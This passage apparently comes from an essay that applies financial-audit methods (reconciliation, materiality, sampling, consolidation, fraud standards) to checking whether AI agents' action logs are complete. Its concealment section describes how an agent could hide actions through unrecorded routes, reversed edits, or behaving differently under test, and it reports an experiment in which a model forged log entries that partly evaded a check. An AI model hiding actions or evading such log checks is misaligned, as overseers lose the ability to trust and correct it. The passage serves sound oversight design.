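| Tests of controls over cash | A harmless attempt by each route out | A list of routes taken from the environment itself | Actions by routes missing from the list |
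| Two brokers' reports of one order | Matching the agent's log with a tool server's | The server's log, with shared identifiers | Events missing from both logs |
| Test data | Known actions traced into the log | The reviewer's own list of those actions | Omissions that the test actions don't trigger |
| Analytical procedures | Comparing the log with usage totals | The provider's bill or a network counter | Actions too small to affect the total noticeably |

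### Double entry

Double entry has no full counterpart in an agent's log. Bookkeepers record every transaction as two equal amounts, a debit in one account and a credit in another. When the wholesaler receives $6,500 of coffee in December and will pay for it in January, the journal entry is:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | $6,500 | |
| Owed to suppliers | | $6,500 |

To check the books, the bookkeeper lists every account's balance and adds up the debits and credits. Suppose both totals were $400,000 before the coffee arrived.

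| What the bookkeeper enters | Total debits | Total credits | Do the books balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | $406,500 | $406,500 | Yes |
| The debit only | $406,500 | $400,000 | No |
| Neither half | $400,000 | $400,000 | Yes |

Recording only one half of the entry would unbalance the books by $6,500, though most accounting software rejects such an entry. If nobody tells the bookkeeper about the delivery, the more likely mistake is to leave out both halves, and then the books still balance. Double entry never gave much protection against unrecorded transactions, so its absence from agent logs matters less than it might seem.

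Double entry is more useful for testing completeness when an outside party also keeps a record of one of the two accounts. Opening cash plus receipts minus payments should equal closing cash, which the bank records independently. If the bookkeeper leaves out both halves of a $9,000 payment, the books still balance, but recorded cash is $9,000 higher than the balance on the bank statement.

A reviewer can make similar comparisons for an agent:

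- **Tokens.** If the model provider bills for 1,190,000 tokens and the calls in the log add up to 1,150,000, the reviewer has 40,000 to explain.
- **Bytes.** If a network counter shows that nine megabytes left the agent's machine and the recorded calls account for one, the agent or another program sent the other eight.
- **Files.** The reviewer copies a folder before the run, applies every logged edit to the copy and compares it with the real folder afterwards. Any difference points to a change missing from the log.

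The token and byte comparisons are approximate because a provider may bill for retries or reasoning that the harness never receives, and every network connection adds some data of its own. A program may also contact a website without using any tokens. The file comparison is exact, which makes it the closest of the three to a bank reconciliation, but it misses reads and any edit that the agent reversed before the run ended.

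### Materiality

A 16-character password takes up about 16 bytes, too little to notice in any of these totals. Auditors also disregard small amounts, but they have a rule for deciding what is small. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, which follows the US Supreme Court, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

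Auditors have to turn this definition into an amount of money for the accounts as a whole. They then set a lower limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement, so that several small errors are unlikely to add up to a material one. At the wholesaler, materiality might be $20,000 and tolerable misstatement for supplier debts $12,000, so a single missing invoice for $300 would be too small to matter.

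An agent's log has no natural unit like the dollar for measuring omissions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and its log omits one, the log is missing only 0.01 per cent of them. But if the missing action posted an administrator's password on a public website, it may account for all the harm the agent caused.

An accountant could reply that materiality has never depended on size alone. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects exclusive reliance on numerical thresholds, such as the common rule of thumb that an error under 5 per cent doesn't matter. It lists reasons a small misstatement might be material, including that it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 14* gives the example of a small illegal payment that could lead to a large liability. The leaked password is similar, since a tiny action may have large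 consequences.

This reply helps more with judging an omission than with finding one. The PCAOB accepts in AS 2105 that it is ordinarily not practical to design tests for misstatements that are material only for qualitative reasons. An auditor who comes across the illegal payment has to take it seriously, but would not normally have designed a test to find it, whereas a reviewer worried about leaked passwords has to design a test for leaks.

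A more helpful rule is in AS 2105, which requires a lower materiality threshold for any account where a smaller error would influence investors, for instance because of a conflict of interest. An operator could likewise tolerate a few missing records of directory listings in an agent's log, but no missing records of payments, external emails or password use.

The other rule concerns a company's books rather than its published accounts. US law requires listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail". The SEC staff explain that the level of detail required is what would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs, and doesn't depend on materiality. Failing to record even an immaterial item can therefore break the law. Companies don't have to spend heavily to correct small errors, but they can't excuse every omission because it is small.

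This is a better model for an agent's log, which is also a working record rather than a published summary. The bulletin gives the staff's views and isn't a rule, so it can serve only as a model. The Federal Register version (1999) also cautions that the bulletin isn't definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts.

### Sampling

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, auditors can accept the uncertainty of sampling if the cost and time of examining all the data justify it, given the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, they have to examine all the data.

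Suppose a gateway recorded all 10,000 of the agent's actions. A reviewer who traced a random 299 of them would have about a 3 per cent chance of picking the one involving the password. The sample would probably miss it, as it would a rare fault in Copilot's log.

Projecting a sample's result is also less informative for an agent's log than for a set of accounts. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatement in 50 items out of 1,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account. A reviewer who finds one missing action in a random sample of 50 out of 1,000 can project about 20 in total, but can't tell whether the other 19 were all harmless or whether one involved the password.

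Software can usually match all 10,000 actions with little more work than matching 299. The PCAOB lists automation as a situation in which auditors might examine every item. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) reports that some auditors already use software to test the details of a whole population. For agents, matching every action answers most of the objection to sampling.

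Matching entries doesn't help when the missing item was never in the population, as the PCAOB also warns. If the password left through a shared folder that the gateway doesn't cover, matching every entry in the gateway's log wouldn't reveal it.

### What counts as an item, and whose it is

Accountants have detailed rules about when an event belongs in the books. If a wholesaler orders next month's coffee, the order is a commitment but usually not yet a debt, so the ledger is complete without it. Operators of AI agents have to decide what belongs in a log without a common set of rules. If an agent emails a customer promising a refund, the log could record an email, a promise to pay, or both.

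Accounting rules also cover whose transactions belong in a company's accounts. A parent company normally has to combine its subsidiaries' figures with its own, which is called consolidation. Enron, a US energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had kept debt off its balance sheet by placing it in entities it treated as separate. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity out if, among other conditions, an independent investor had put in at least 3 per cent of the entity's capital and could lose that money. In November 2001 Enron announced that three of these entities belonged in its accounts, and it restated its results back to 1997.

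A ledger that included every loan in Enron's own name would still have left out the debts of its special-purpose entities. Tracing could not have shown whether the omission was an error, because an auditor first had to decide whether the entities belonged in Enron's accounts.

Agents raise the same question when they start other agents or leave programs running. Suppose an agent is preparing a report on suppliers and involves four others in the work:

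| Who or what acts | Connection with the agent | Does its work belong in the agent's log? |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent | The agent started it and gave it a password | Yes |
| A program the agent wrote | The agent ran it | Yes |
| A scheduled job | The agent created it, but the computer's scheduler starts it each Monday | Depends on the operator's rule |
| A supplier's own agent | It answered a question from the agent | No, but the question does |

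If an agent's log has only one entry for a sub-agent, "asked for a summary of prices", the log could omit fifty emails that the sub-agent sent, even though every entry is true. An operator could create this gap by accident, since a harness may keep each sub-agent's log in a separate file.

Consolidation also requires accountants to remove transactions within the group, so that a sale from one subsidiary to another doesn't inflate the group's revenue. A reviewer who combines the logs of an agent and its sub-agents would have to do the same with the messages between them, or the totals would count each message twice.

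Agents may be easier to audit than companies in one respect. An operating system normally tracks which program started which, so a reviewer can often follow an agent's programs without interpreting contracts. The outside ledger in Dai and colleagues' experiment listed every program that started, so it would have shown the program in the example, though not necessarily what that program did.

The chain breaks at the scheduled job because the scheduler, not the agent, started it. It also breaks when agents cooperate but neither started the other, as in July 2026. The rules for companies no longer look only at formal ties. For many entities like Enron's, US accountants now ask who directs the most important activities and who stands to gain or lose significantly from the entity. An operator could adopt a similar rule and log everything that acts on the agent's instructions or with its credentials,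 no matter what started it. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

### Concealment

A test that is good at finding mistakes may miss deliberate concealment. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* gives this as one reason why even a properly conducted audit can miss a fraud. Managers can order staff to change records or override a control that otherwise works, and an outsider can help them by sending the auditor a false confirmation. A secret side agreement can change what a contract means without changing its text. Auditors are not experts in detecting forged documents, and the standard doesn't require them to be.

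An agent might hide an action without outside help. It could send data by a route that nobody records, or make a change and undo it before anyone looks.

| | Managers | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | Silence from staff, and sometimes help from a bank or supplier | A route that nobody records, or access to the record |
| What may expose them | A witness, a creditor or a record they couldn't change | A later effect, or a record the agent didn't know about |
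| What limits them | Other people's honesty, and the risk of prison | The access that the operator has given it |
| Evidence of intent | Emails and testimony | Written reasoning, if the operator keeps it |

It isn't obvious whether concealment by a company's managers or by an AI agent is harder to detect. Managers usually have more influence over outside evidence, because they choose the company's banks and suppliers and can offer them business. But a large fraud involves many people, any of whom could report it. An agent has no colleagues who could do so, though it may leave a transcript of its reasoning, which auditors rarely have for a finance director. The transcript may not reflect everything that influenced the agent's decisions, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a complete account.

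The operator also has more control over an agent than a board has over its managers. According to the PCAOB, fraud generally involves an incentive, an opportunity and a way to justify the act. A company can't run its finances without giving somebody the opportunity, but an operator can often remove an agent's opportunity by closing the routes the agent doesn't need. This makes the agent less useful.

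Dai and colleagues tested their check against an attacker who knew how it worked. They gave a model the rules and the ledger, then asked it over two rounds to write 100 false entries that the check would miss. The check caught all 65 entries with new text but passed the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log, because it tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. The accounting equivalent is using one delivery note to support two sales. The researchers repaired the check so that each item in the ledger could support only one entry, and it then caught all 50 attempts in the second round. However, the repaired check also flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness, where the original had flagged none.

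The test is encouraging, but it concerned false entries, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would detect an agent that deliberately chose an unrecorded route. Surprise checks, which accounting already uses, would help with either problem. Auditors sometimes count cash or stock without warning so that nobody can prepare. A reviewer could also test an agent's log at unpredictable times and through ordinary accounts, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

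### Who controls the second record

One company often runs the agent, the gateway and the log, so agreement between the records may show only that the company's systems are consistent. The PCAOB's AS 1105 addresses a related problem, which is how to judge evidence from a company's own expert, such as a valuation. The auditor should assess whether the company could significantly affect the expert's judgement through employment, ownership, money or a contract. A reviewer could ask the same about whoever writes the second record, and also ask who has permission to delete it.

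How much independence the reviewer needs depends on whom they suspect. In this table, "yes" means the second record could reveal an omission if the action reached that record and the agent can't change it.

| Who keeps the second record | The harness has a fault | The agent hides an action | The agent's team hides it | Senior managers hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same team, with a separate program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
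| Another team in the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An outside company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it helps them |

Accountants reply that auditors routinely use company records after testing them or the controls over them. This answer works well for an operator checking its own agent, but less well for a customer, a regulator or someone the agent has harmed, because they may have reason to doubt the operator's managers.

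An outside copy of the records is very useful for these tests. In part of the Hearsay experiment, the model provider's copies confirmed the ledger. Dai and colleagues describe their ledger without such a copy as "a consistency check under the operator's control", which is also a fair description of most gateways.

Even the provider's copy may not be independent. When an AI developer runs its own agents on its own models, as OpenAI did in July 2026, the operator and the provider are the same company. An outsider would then need records from someone else, such as a cloud host or the owner of a service the agents used.

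The reviewer's independence also matters, particularly when the audited party sets the scope. Zhao leaves it aside. Accountants haven't fully solved this problem either, since companies generally pay their own auditors, but they do have rules, such as that the auditor of a US public company may not own its shares or keep its books. Reviewers of agent logs have no comparable rules that all of them must follow.

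### Where agents are easier to audit

Agent actions are in some ways easier to record than company transactions. A bookkeeper may enter a purchase days after the delivery and have to decide which year it belongs to or estimate its value. A gateway can record an agent's action just before carrying it out, and doesn't have to put a price on it. Recording at that moment avoids many of the cut-off errors that auditors look for, at least for actions that take effect immediately. But faulty software may repeat the same omission thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a tired bookkeeper's mistakes usually vary from day to day.

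Matching is often simpler for agent logs as well, because a call can have a unique identifier that appears in both logs. In accounting, a customer may pay three invoices with one transfer, minus a discount and a refund, and somebody has to work out which payment settles which debt. Software could use the identifiers to compare the two logs every hour, while the evidence is still available and before the agent does more damage. Financial auditors typically give their opinion once a year, months after many of the transactions.

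Replay is harder to assess. Its accounting counterpart is reperformance, in which auditors independently carry out a procedure that the company's staff performed earlier. Auditors can recalculate a year's interest but can't rerun the year itself, whereas a reviewer can rerun an agent hundreds of times on copies of the same files.

A second run may differ from the first. Dai and colleagues note that chance affected the results of the runs in their experiment. Websites and databases may also have changed since the original run. If the agent emails a password in 3 out of 100 new runs, the reviewer learns that it can do this, but not whether it did so in the original run.

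A reviewer could get closer to the original by replaying the recorded inputs instead of asking the model for new replies:

1. Install the version of the harness that the operator used, in an isolated environment.
2. Feed it the model's replies and the tools' results from the log, in the same order.
3. Record every tool call that the harness tries to make, without letting any of them reach a real service.
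4. Compare those calls with the calls in the log.

If a reviewer reruns the harness on the same inputs and it tries to send an email twice, but the log shows only one attempt, the reviewer has found a possible omission without needing the mail server's log. This works only if the harness behaves the same way on every run, so the operator may also have to record the time, the settings and any random numbers the harness used.

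Replay has the same limit as vouching, because it starts from the log. If the harness never recorded one of the model's replies, the reviewer can't feed it back in, and any action that followed from that reply will be missing from the replay. To find the missing reply, the reviewer would still need a copy recorded by something other than the harness, such as the model provider.
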